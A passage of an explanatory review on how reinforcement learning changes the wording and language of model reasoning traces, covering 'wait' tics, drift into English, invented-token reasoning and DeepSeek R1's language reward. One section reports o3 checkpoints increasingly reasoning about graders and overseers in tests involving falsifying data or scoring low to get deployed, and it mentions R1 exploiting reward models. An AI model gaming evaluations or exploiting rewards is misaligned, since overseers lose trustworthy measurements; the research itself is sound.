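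The form of "wait" also changed, in ways that no answer checker could reward directly. The share of uses written as "Wait," with a capital and a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%. Chains such as "Wait, wait" became nearly twice as common, and sentences that began with the word shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1. At a lower sampling temperature, which makes the model favor its most probable tokens more strongly, the final checkpoint wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29% of its responses reached the length limit. This rate looks more like looping than checking, so a word that is a useful signal in one setting can be a tic in another.

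The role of "wait" also depends on where it appears in the trace. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (*Oops, Wait*, 2026) cut traces short at successive points and asked the model for its answer each time. The probability of the correct answer often jumped suddenly. A "wait" before the jump usually extended or revised the reasoning, while one after it re-checked a decision the model had already made.

Hwang and colleagues also found that "wait" was more common in incorrect traces. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the average probability of opening a new paragraph with the word was 15.4% in correct traces and 25.8% in incorrect ones. But the comparison pools easy and hard questions, so difficulty alone could explain the gap.

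A more direct test is to ban the word. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) did this with 17 keywords, five of which are also on DeepSeek's list, in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They lowered the scores of all tokens containing the keywords so far that the model would almost never choose one. They tested QwQ-32B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3-32B on three sets of competition problems. Traces became 13% to 31% shorter. Accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME changed by between −2.2 and +3.3 points, which is at most about one problem on a 30-problem test.

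The models kept checking their work without the banned words. In one example, Qwen3-32B still discarded a false root and tested its solution in both original equations. Without the ban, it had derived essentially the same algebra five times. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method that blocks "wait" only where the model gives it a low probability, as it typically does before re-checks that merely confirm earlier work. Outputs became shorter without losing accuracy, and here too the model could introduce necessary checks with other words. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), penalizing eight such words and phrases shortened responses on MATH-500 by about 1,000 tokens each, with little loss of accuracy.

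Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*. Accuracy fell substantially when they blocked words such as "wait", "hmm", "so" and "therefore", while blocking the same number of random tokens had little effect. Part of the disagreement may be due to their including "so" and "therefore", which introduce conclusions and which Hwang and colleagues found were more common in correct traces. Banning these two words may disrupt a derivation in a way that banning "wait" does not.

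The type of model also seems to matter. Qian and colleagues worked mostly with distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's traces. Wang and colleagues also saw larger losses in distilled models, of more than five points on the 2024 AIME and more than 12 on the 2025 one. They argue that these models depend on the structure of the traces they imitated. But their distilled models had 4 to 14 billion parameters, against 32 billion for the Qwen3 model trained with reinforcement learning, so size could also explain the difference. Kimi-VL, a model that works with images, also lost 7.25 points on one visual benchmark under the ban, while its traces shrank by 60%.

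The word "wait" seems largely replaceable in bigger models trained with reinforcement learning. Some of the checking it introduces is useful, and some is redundant. These bans apply to finished models, and neither Wang and colleagues nor Qian and colleagues tested R1-Zero. "Wait" could have helped R1-Zero while the word was becoming more common in training and become unnecessary later, as the vestigial-reasoning argument predicts.

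### Words that changed their meaning in o3

DeepSeek counted words but didn't examine whether their meanings changed. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI did both for OpenAI's o3. They followed o3 through part of its reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training.

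The developers ran successive checkpoints through five test scenarios that were not part of this training. In one, the model records measurements at a treatment plant and has an incentive to falsify them. In another, it answers a survey in private and then has to give a copy to a safety board. The other three are an impossible programming task, a quiz where a high score would block the model's deployment, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

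For each checkpoint, Schoen and Nitishinskaya measured how often the model used "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", and what share of those uses referred to something outside the story. In the treatment plant scenario, for example, "watchers" could mean the plant's inspectors, who are part of the story, or whoever is grading the model.

The words were rare early in training. They later became more frequent, and a growing share of their uses referred to graders or overseers outside the scenario. This is semantic drift, a gradual change in what the model uses a word to mean. The share is better evidence of drift than the count, because the model also reasoned about oversight more often as training continued, which would make any word for an overseer more common. Longer traces don't fully explain the increase in reasoning about oversight, because in the treatment-plant scenario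 it became more common while the traces stayed about the same length.

The model also used "Redwood" loosely. Redwood Research is an AI safety organization. METR, which evaluates advanced models, had noted that GPT-5 sometimes recognized an evaluation but named the wrong organization, such as Redwood, as its source. According to OpenAI's post, the model seems to use the name for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation, so it may not have been mistaken about who ran the test. Across the five scenarios, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI", usually in passages about deception, evaluation or alignment. Some uses came up when the model recalled "similar tasks" that it may have invented.

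Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to notice these shifts. An earlier study led by Schoen had compared word use with general web text. That method readily catches "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", but it is less suited to "watchers" or "scoreboard", which can fit into an ordinary sentence. Frequency alone can't show that a familiar word has a new meaning, and a person who reads a single trace may assume the usual one.

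The reason the model settled on these words is harder to determine. Reasoning about what a grader will check could plausibly help it earn reward, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe such reasoning as broadly useful. That might explain why the topic spread, but not why the model wrote "watchers" instead of "graders". The word could have come from the base model, or chance could have favored it early on, and a single run isn't enough to tell which. Reasoning about oversight also increased in more recent OpenAI runs, but the post doesn't report whether the same words appeared.

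The post also doesn't describe the reward function for this run, so an extra term, such as a penalty on length, could have influenced the wording. Researchers disagree about whether outcome-only training causes this kind of drift in wording by default. The o3 record shows drift during one company's reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

### When o3's repeated strings appeared

People have often cited strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", the best-known oddities in o3's traces, as a product of outcome-only training. Schoen originally attributed all of the degradation to reinforcement learning for capabilities. He later gained access to transcripts from before o3's safety training and found that they lacked the released model's extreme repetition. He now attributes most of the repetition to the supervised safety training that followed the reinforcement learning.

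This is plausible because OpenAI's safety method, as *Deliberative alignment* describes it, includes supervised fine-tuning on examples that contain the chain of thought. This stage can therefore change the wording of a trace directly. No one has published an account of how these examples would cause repetition. If the fine-tuning data contained a few garbled traces, the model might have copied them. The training might also have disrupted previously stable habits.

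Most of the extreme repetition appeared after safety training, but the model was already using odd words before it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya quote excerpts from a late checkpoint before safety training in which the model writes that the people monitoring it "can inspect vantage of conversation" and inserts "(makes illusions)" into a sentence about its final reward. Kou and colleagues cite Schoen's earlier study as finding that o3's hard-to-read terms became more frequent during reinforcement learning.

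This weakens the claim that outcome-only training caused the repeated strings. Transcripts from the released o3 can't support that claim alone, because they reflect both stages of training. The evidence for drift in words like "watchers" is unaffected, since it comes from checkpoints saved before the safety training.

Schoen's explanation for the repetition is uncertain. It is based on reading transcripts, without a published count of repeated strings at each checkpoint. It also relies on comparing a late capabilities checkpoint with the finished model, and OpenAI may have changed several things in between. Comparing the finished model with a version of o3 that skipped only the supervised stage would be a much better test.

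### A tic that OpenAI traced to a reward

OpenAI has traced one verbal tic to its source, although the tic appeared in answers to users. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

The first clue was a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

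OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets, although nobody had written a rule favoring those words. This comparison measures the reward gap from the policy-gradient formula, $s_1 - s_0$, with average scores in place of success rates.

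The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, yet the tic grew by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Tics can also spread through supervised fine-tuning, because developers sometimes reuse a model's outputs as training examples. A model can then learn to imitate a tic that was rewarded in an earlier stage. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as related tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

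OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored creature words and filtered those words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to avoid mentioning these creatures.

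## Training experiments that leave the language of reasoning free

The records from DeepSeek and OpenAI each cover a single run. Other researchers have trained many smaller models with no reward for the language or vocabulary of the trace, and measured what the models wrote.

If the choice of language were unrelated to success, different runs should drift in different directions, and a language that appeared in only a few outputs at the start would be more likely to disappear than to become dominant.

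### Reasoning that drifts into English

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports the most detailed experiment on this question. The researchers used GPT-4o to translate GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian. They then trained three small models on the translations with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. OLMo-2 1B had learned mainly from English text, while Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B were more multilingual. The researchers measured the language of each trace by removing formulas and symbols and counting how many of the remaining words were in the target language's script.

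The clearest change came when Llama trained on Ukrainian problems. Between about steps 100 and 250, its traces switched from Ukrainian to English while its accuracy rose sharply. By the end of training, accuracy on the Ukrainian test problems had risen from 53.8% to 70.9%, and the share of Ukrainian words had fallen from 82.9% to 0.3%. The researchers call this cross-lingual collapse. The table gives the share of words in the problems' language before and after training, and the change in accuracy in percentage points.

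| Language of the problems | OLMo-2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 75.8% → 0.3% (+34.3) | 95.5% → 94.1% (+7.4) | 92.3% → 92.9% (+1.3) |
| Japanese | 86.2% → 2.3% (+45.4) | 97.0% → 96.4% (+6.6) | 96.5% → 95.8% (+7.5) |
| Korean | 93.7% → 14.3% (+39.9) | 90.5% → 82.4% (+14.5) | 96.7% → 94.3% (+3.5) |
| Thai | 81.7% → 1.4% (+27.2) | 94.2% → 84.1% (+16.3) | 87.2% → 8.3% (+31.7) |
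| Ukrainian | 75.8% → 0.3% (+37.8) | 82.9% → 0.3% (+17.1) | 98.8% → 99.3% (+4.9) |

This pattern would be unlikely if the choice of language had no effect on reward. In the seven runs that collapsed, English made up only 5% to 17% of the words at the start, so it should have become rarer if common languages were simply displacing less common ones. Instead, English became dominant in all seven, and no run moved far away from it. According to the researchers, the models occasionally tried English during training and solved more problems that way, so GRPO reinforced the English outputs.

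The accuracy figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. Accuracy rose by 17 to 45 points in the runs that collapsed and by 1 to 16 in the others. But OLMo-2 started with very low accuracy and had more room to improve, and Llama gained almost as much in Thai, which it mostly kept, as in Ukrainian, which it abandoned. Why Llama collapsed in Ukrainian but not Thai, and Qwen in Thai but not Ukrainian, is also hard to explain. Each combination of model and language has only one result, so chance may have determined whether a model started using English early enough for it to spread.

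The difficulty of the training problems also affects which language a model reasons in. After 2,000 steps on GSM8K, Qwen still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean. When harder problems were added to the training set, that share fell to 14.5% and accuracy rose from 43.1% to 47.5%. Accuracy on the harder MATH-500 test rose from 27.1% to 46.7%, although practice on harder problems would probably have improved this score in any language. The shift away from Korean carried over to general-knowledge questions asked in Korean, where the share of Korean words fell from 71.6% to 23.4%.

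Adding a reward for words in the target language almost completely prevented the collapse in Llama's Ukrainian run, but accuracy improved somewhat less than it did without the reward. This is better evidence that English was useful, because the researchers changed the language directly instead of only observing it.

Other experiments have found the same drift, but their results differ on how much English helps. In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), models trained on Chinese or German problems never reasoned consistently in those languages. A language reward raised the German model's consistency to 99.9%, but its accuracy fell from 61.4% to 52.0%. *LANG* (2026) reports a milder effect in the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ordinary GRPO raised accuracy on a multilingual math test by a relative 9.0%, but language consistency was 16.5% lower than with a method that only changes the prompt.

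*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment with a small model in which an accuracy-only reward reduced language consistency to zero, and a language reward restored it without reducing accuracy. The model's switch of language may have been useful only for a while, or may have spread by accident.

English may also have an advantage because models have had more practice reasoning in it. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) compared models rewarded for reasoning in English with models rewarded for reasoning in the language of the prompt. English was better on average, but the difference was smaller than in earlier work that hadn't given models sustained training in the other languages. If so, the reward gap reinforces itself, because a model that rarely uses a language gets little practice in it, stays less reliable in it and comes to use it even less.

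### Mixed languages in the Tina checkpoints

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* includes a small attempt to measure the reward gap during training. The researchers used checkpoints of Tina-Open-RS1, a 1.5-billion-parameter model made by applying GRPO to a small set of weights added to a distilled version of R1. They gave each checkpoint English problems from MATH-500 and compared the scores of outputs that mixed Chinese and English with those of outputs in one language.

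| Training step | Share of outputs that mixed languages | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |

The share of outputs that mixed languages rose from a quarter to 100%. Up to step 800, mixed outputs scored 0.14 to 0.26 higher than the rest. The reward didn't refer to language, but it seems to have favored mixing, since a neutral trait would show no consistent gap.

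At step 1,200 the gap reversed, contrary to the paper's statement that mixed outputs consistently scored higher, yet mixing continued to spread. The reversal may be noise. Every share in the table is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests only 64 outputs per checkpoint. If so, only nine outputs at step 1,200 were in a single language, and the earlier gaps are also uncertain, at roughly one to two standard errors each. Alternatively, mixing may already have been so common that it displaced single-language outputs without any advantage in reward.

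A more basic weakness of the comparison is that differences in difficulty alone could explain the gap if the outputs cover several problems. GRPO compares outputs that answer the same question, and the paper describes its scores as relative to the group average, but the published figures match the result of subtracting one overall average for each checkpoint. Recalculating the gap separately for each problem would show whether difficulty explains it.

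It is also unclear how far the result applies to other models. The same researchers found no language switches when they gave English prompts to the distilled R1 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, although they had those models always pick the most probable token. They say their claim that reinforcement learning promotes language mixing is preliminary.

### Making Chinese reasoning pay

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) set how much a language helped, which researchers had to estimate in the experiments so far. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of easy multiple-choice science questions, which were equally hard under both labels. They then fine-tuned Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from Google, so that its language of reasoning determined whether it would answer.

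| | Questions labeled A | Questions labeled B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in English | Trained to answer; correct 90% of the time | Trained to refuse; refused 98% of the time |
| Reasoning in Chinese | Trained to refuse; refused 98% of the time | Trained to answer; correct 88% of the time |

The fine-tuning data had equal numbers of examples in each of the four cells. The researchers made them by sampling the model's English reasoning and having the model translate it into Chinese. For the two refusal cells, they replaced only the final answer with a refusal code, so a model that refused could still have worked out the answer.

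After this stage, the model reasoned in Chinese on 40% of the A questions and 42% of the B questions. It answered 55% of the A questions and 38% of the B questions correctly.

Barzdukas and colleagues then ran 200 steps of GRPO on B questions alone. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of language. The model's use of Chinese reasoning on B questions rose from 42% to 97%, and its accuracy on them rose from 38% to 87%. It also switched to Chinese on A questions, reasoning in it 95% of the time. Since it had learned to refuse A questions when it reasoned in Chinese, its accuracy on them fell from 55% to 11%.

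The choice of language, rather than greater skill at science, accounts for almost all of the improvement on B. Before reinforcement learning, the model reasoned in Chinese 42% of the time and was correct in 88% of those cases, which predicts an accuracy of about 37%. Afterwards it reasoned in Chinese 97% of the time, and the same calculation gives about 85%. Both predictions are within two points of the measured accuracy.

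On B questions, the model was correct 88% of the time in Chinese and at most 2% of the time in English, a reward gap of about 86 points, where a neutral trait would have a gap of zero. This gap outweighed the penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model, even though that penalty was 40 times as strong as the one in R1-Zero's training.

The result on A questions is more surprising because Chinese was a serious disadvantage on them. Training never included A questions, so it didn't correct the habit when it spread to them. A trait that is useful during training can therefore be harmful when people use the model.

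In another version of the experiment, the model signed each answer as "Alice" or "Bob" instead of changing language. Fine-tuning had taught it to answer A questions and refuse B questions as Alice, and to do the reverse as Bob. Reinforcement learning on A questions made a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters sign nearly everything as Alice, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. Training on B questions shifted it to Bob instead, and its accuracy on A questions fell to zero. Because the names are interchangeable, the outcome depended only on the behavior that fine-tuning had attached to each one.

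The paper also includes a theorem about models that choose among several fixed ways of responding. If two of them tie for the highest reward and another earns less, plain gradient ascent increases the ratio of the more common one to the less common one. If all options earn the same reward, nothing changes. For a quirk with no effect on reward, this means the more common variant crowds out the less common one only while the model still gives some lower-reward responses. Natural gradient, another common form of the update, leaves the ratio unchanged, so the effect also depends on the algorithm.

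The setup is deliberately artificial. In ordinary training, the language of reasoning rarely determines whether the model answers at all, and the labels made the two sets of questions very easy to tell apart. The language experiment used three random seeds and 200 test questions per label. It shows that rewarding answers alone can select a language of reasoning, but not how often this happens in normal training.

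### Reasoning in an invented vocabulary

Chinese and English words already had meanings for the models in these experiments. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) had models reason in 64 new tokens that initially meant nothing. The tokens had names such as "token F", and their internal representations started as random numbers.

Ramji and colleagues used a warm-up stage to make the invented tokens useful to the model. They gave it a problem, an ordinary written solution, a sequence of invented tokens and the answer. While the model learned to produce the answer, they blocked its direct access to the written solution, so information from the solution could reach the answer only through the invented tokens. They then trained the model to write the tokens from the problem alone, and repeated both steps three times.

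The model was then trained with GRPO, during which it could write up to 128 invented tokens before answering in ordinary language. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, provided the reward by scoring the response from 0 to 10 for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and clarity. These criteria are broader than those of outcome-only training, but none of them favored one invented token over another.

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 88.0% after the warm-up to 90.8%. The model used an average of 144 tokens per problem, including the answer. A version that reasoned in words after similar training reached 92.6% with 1,671 tokens.

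Training also made token F much more common than any other token in the vocabulary. The token frequencies came to resemble those of words in natural language, where a few words are very common and most are rare. Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reuses some tokens for ideas that come up often.

A second run, which skipped the warm-up and went straight to reinforcement learning, makes that interpretation less certain. Token T became the most common, although several others eventually came close. Accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 82.4% for the original model, so a token can become dominant without making the model more accurate. Sampling noise or an accidental link with good answers could explain the rise of token T, and either could also have contributed to the rise of token F.

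To check whether the sequences carried information, Ramji and colleagues shuffled the invented tokens before the model wrote its answer. The table shows how much the score on each test fell.

| Test | Loss before reinforcement learning | Loss after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (math problems) | 4.2 points | 7.8 points |
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 3.7 points | 6.0 points |
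| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 5.3 points | 8.7 points |

If the order had not mattered, shuffling it should have made little difference. The losses from shuffling grew on all three tests during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the model came to rely more on order. Some of the loss could also occur because shuffled sequences are unfamiliar to the model, and this explanation becomes more plausible as training makes the usual sequences more predictable.

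Shuffling doesn't explain why token F became common, because it leaves the number of each token unchanged. A better test of token F's role would be to replace it with another token throughout and measure accuracy immediately and after some retraining.

### How a choice can be arbitrary and still matter

The 64 invented tokens started out interchangeable, so the choice among them was arbitrary. After training, however, a model may depend on the particular tokens it has learned to use, because the same network writes the trace and later reads it, and must use each token consistently in both roles.

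Suppose a model has to note early in a problem that it should subtract something at the end. It can write either token F or token T as a reminder. Let $r$ be the probability that it later treats F as the signal to subtract, and $1-r$ the probability that it treats T that way. If the model succeeds only when it recognizes its own reminder, it succeeds with probability $r$ after writing F and $1-r$ after writing T. The reward gap in favor of writing F is

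$$s_1 - s_0 = r - (1-r) = 2r - 1$$

When $r$ is 0.5, the gap is zero and neither F nor T has an advantage. If chance raises $r$ to 0.55, F gains a 10-point advantage and training makes the model write it more often. Reading F as the signal then becomes more useful. If the model writes F with probability $p$, the gap in favor of reading it that way is $2p-1$. The two habits reinforce each other until the model always uses F. If chance had favored T, the model would have settled on T and done equally well.

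Sampling noise therefore determines which token the model settles on. If the habit had no effect on whether outputs succeed, it would continue to drift, but it becomes useful and then stable because outputs that depart from it start to fail.

This complicates the tests for telling the routes apart. Repeated runs would end up with different tokens, which would suggest that the choice is noise, but replacing the token in a finished model would reduce accuracy, as if that particular token were useful. Retraining the model after the replacement would help, because the model should recover with the new token if any token can work.

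In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) looked for this kind of divergence in ordinary language. They trained each of three base models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K five times with outcome-only reinforcement learning and five times with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. They then cut each trace short at different points and had other models predict the trained model's final answer from the partial trace, without seeing the question. A trace counted as legible if the predictions matched that answer.

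The readers followed Llama's and Gemma's traces less well after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, even when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. In one example, a Llama model confused the price of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Qwen's traces were about equally legible with both methods. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after its answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts mainly when a model has to learn something new.

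Sullivan and Koller also had models from the same family read one another's traces. For Llama and Gemma, models from separate reinforcement-learning runs were worse at interpreting one another's traces than models from separate fine-tuning runs. The reverse was true for Qwen. They checked that the models were using their own traces to reach their answers, so at least some of this wording seems to have been specific to a run and useful to the model that wrote it.

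The fine-tuned models all imitated the same written solutions, which would make them easy for one another to read. Some of the difference between them and the models trained by reinforcement learning could therefore come from fine-tuning making its runs more alike, even if reinforcement learning did not make its runs diverge. Measuring how well the original base model could read each run's output would help separate the two effects. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift was much milder than the unreadable passages some large models produce.

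Their paper proves that outcome-only training allows unlimited drift from human language, while supervised fine-tuning sets a limit. This doesn't predict that drift will occur. They also prove that any fixed limit on drift restricts the highest reward a model can reach, and argue that readable reasoning may therefore require giving up some performance. The proof doesn't establish this, because its measure of drift covers the final answer as well as the trace. A model would count as drifting if it became more certain of the right answers than human writers are, even if its reasoning stayed in plain English.

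## Why developers added rewards for a single language, and what they cost

Sullivan and Koller suggest that readable reasoning may require giving up some performance. DeepSeek had already made this trade-off when it turned R1-Zero into R1, adding a reward for reasoning in one language and accepting slightly lower performance.

### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. It began by fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand readable traces, known as cold-start data. To make this data, DeepSeek sampled several R1-Zero traces for each problem, kept those with correct answers, and used automatic rules to remove any that repeated themselves or mixed languages. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, then edited the remaining traces. Guo and colleagues quote its instructions, which included "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question."

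The second stage was reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and for keeping to one language. DeepSeek then sampled new traces from the resulting model and again kept only the correct ones. It still had to discard traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, because the output was "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". About 600,000 reasoning examples remained, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks.

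For the third stage, DeepSeek fine-tuned a model on all 800,000 examples. According to the supplement, this was the original base model, not the one that had just been through reinforcement learning. If so, the second stage influenced R1 mainly through the traces it produced.

The last stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, still with the language reward. DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 because higher temperatures produced incoherent text at this stage. It used neural reward models only in the final 400 steps, since the model learned to exploit them in longer runs.

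*DeepSeek-R1* reports the model's test scores after each stage. In the table, CNMO is a Chinese high school mathematics olympiad, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test. All scores are percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| After cold-start fine-tuning | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 |
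| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| After the second fine-tuning | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The cold start initially lowered the AIME score by almost 19 points and the CNMO score by 30, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Later training more than made up the loss on the AIME, but R1 still scored below R1-Zero, the model with the messier traces, on two difficult reasoning tests, CNMO and GPQA Diamond.

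These differences don't measure how much performance was lost by making the reasoning readable, because too much else differed between R1-Zero and R1. R1-Zero had a much longer run of reinforcement learning, with a higher limit on output length toward the end. R1 was also trained to write, follow instructions and answer general questions, and it became far better at all of these. Isolating the language reward's effect requires two runs that differ only in that reward.

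### The language-consistency reward

The reward is the share of words in the trace that are in the target language:

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{Num}(\text{Words}_{\text{target}})}{\text{Num}(\text{Words})}$$

An English question might produce the trace "Twelve minus five is seven, 所以答案是十四 because seven times two is fourteen", where the Chinese means "so the answer is fourteen". The trace has 11 English words and four Chinese ones (所以, 答案, 是 and 十四), so its reward is 11/15, or about 0.73. For a Chinese question, the same trace would get 4/15, or about 0.27. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so the reward depends on how the program divides the text. If it counted each of the seven characters as a word, the English share would fall to 11/18, or about 0.61.

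DeepSeek added this number directly to the rest of the reward. A correct answer adds 1, and a trace entirely in the target language also adds 1. A model's average reward therefore rises if it loses less than one percentage point of accuracy for each point of consistency it gains. For example, a model that solves 60% of problems with 90% consistency averages 1.50 from the two terms, while one that solves 55% with full consistency averages 1.55.

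GRPO can make small differences in language matter even more. Suppose all 16 outputs for a question are correct. Without the language reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on training. With it, if eight of the traces are entirely in English and the other eight are 98% English, the mean language reward is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.01. The advantages are then +1 and −1, the same as for right and wrong answers in an evenly split group. In an evenly split group, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so the same 0.02 difference in language reward changes an advantage by only about 0.04. The language reward therefore has the most influence on questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

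The formula measures only language mixing, so "Disclaim disclaim illusions" would earn the full score because all its words are English. A model could also raise its score by adding filler. Thirty extra English words would lift the example trace from 0.73 to 0.91 (41/45) without removing any Chinese. DeepSeek dealt with repetition and poor layout separately, by filtering its fine-tuning data.

### The ablation on a 7-billion-parameter model

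Guo and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed, on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. This small model had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek's cleaned-up traces. They trained it with reinforcement learning in two separate runs of about 5,000 steps each, one with the language reward and one without.

Language consistency declined gradually during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Accuracy on the AIME was comparable in the two runs, and accuracy on LiveCodeBench was slightly lower with the reward. The decline was modest in absolute terms, since the scale of the published chart starts at 86%, but consistency had not recovered by the end of training.

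This model had already learned from traces that DeepSeek had filtered to remove mixed languages, but it still drifted away from them. Good examples alone were evidently not enough to keep it in one language.

However, there was only one run of each kind, and an unrewarded trait can drift by chance in a single run. Other experiments found drift in the same direction, which makes the result more credible. The Tina checkpoints mixed languages more and more, and a Llama model trained on Ukrainian problems ended up reasoning almost entirely in English. The stability of the rewarded run is less surprising, because the reward measures the trait that stayed stable.

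The estimate of how much performance fell is weaker. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the test could easily miss a small loss. The drop in coding performance might be partly due to how words were counted. Programming traces contain English keywords and variable names even when the question is in Chinese, and if the program counted these as foreign words, the reward would have penalized useful text. Repeating the runs with code excluded from the count would show whether this matters.

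*DeepSeek-R1* cites the ablation to explain why the developers accepted slightly worse performance from R1, which has 671 billion parameters, nearly 100 times as many as the model in the ablation. Whether the drop in performance grows or shrinks with model size is unknown. In other experiments with small models, the drop ranged from nothing to more than nine points, so the training data and the language probably affect it at least as much as the reward does.

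### Stated and inferred motives

Guo and colleagues write that DeepSeek's reason for the cold start was "primarily product-driven", with an emphasis on user experience. Users can see R1's reasoning, and they tend to find it more intuitive and engaging when it reads like someone thinking in the first person. Reasoning that changes language regardless of the language of the question is harder to understand and less satisfying to read. The developers justify the language reward similarly, saying that it "aligns with human preferences" by making the output more readable.

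DeepSeek's use of the traces suggests a second motive. It trained six publicly released smaller models on the 800,000 examples, so any habit in the examples could have passed to all six. Readable traces are also easier for other researchers to check and reuse. Both are good reasons to filter out mixed languages, but the developers cite only readability and preference when explaining the language reward.

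Oversight is another possible motive. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that when models reason in human language, developers have an unusual opportunity to check the trace, either by reading it or by using another model, for signs that the model intends to misbehave. They warn that this opportunity may be fragile and recommend that developers consider how their training decisions affect it. The paper came out in July 2025, six months after R1, so it can explain why later developers might value readable traces but not why DeepSeek did. DeepSeek did score the trace for harmlessness as a safety measure, but it was checking for harmful text, not for evidence of the model's intentions.

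Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that the first-person style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the vivid reasoning mainly reflects choices made by DeepSeek's engineers. When R1 writes "Hmm, okay, let me break this down", the phrasing is evidence about its fine-tuning data, but not necessarily about how it found the answer.

### Why the mixing wouldn't have faded by itself

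Outcome-only training removes a habit only if the habit makes correct answers less likely. Language mixing doesn't seem to do that reliably. R1-Zero still mixed languages after 10,400 steps, and in the ablation, language consistency was still falling after thousands of steps. If mixing sometimes helps, as the Tina checkpoints tentatively suggest, longer training would increase it.

Users, though, dislike the mixing whether or not it affects the answer. DeepSeek put this preference into both the reward and the training examples, since it could not influence training otherwise, but the problem kept coming back. The model that wrote the traces for the second round of fine-tuning had already trained with the language reward, yet DeepSeek still needed to filter those traces for mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that traces in the last stage still often mixed languages, particularly when the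 training questions came in more than one language.

The finished R1 may still reason and answer in English when someone asks a question in a language other than English or Chinese. The developers suggest this happens because the base model learned mainly from those two languages. The reward may also have contributed. All of the questions in R1's reinforcement learning were in Chinese or English, so the model was never rewarded for keeping to Thai or Ukrainian and would have had to generalize from the two languages it was trained on.

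DeepSeek could have left the trace unchanged and had a second model translate it for users, much as DeepSeek-V3 did for the cold-start examples. This would have avoided any loss of accuracy from the reward. But the second model would have had to process thousands of tokens for each question, and readers would have had to trust that the translation was faithful.

### What other developers reward

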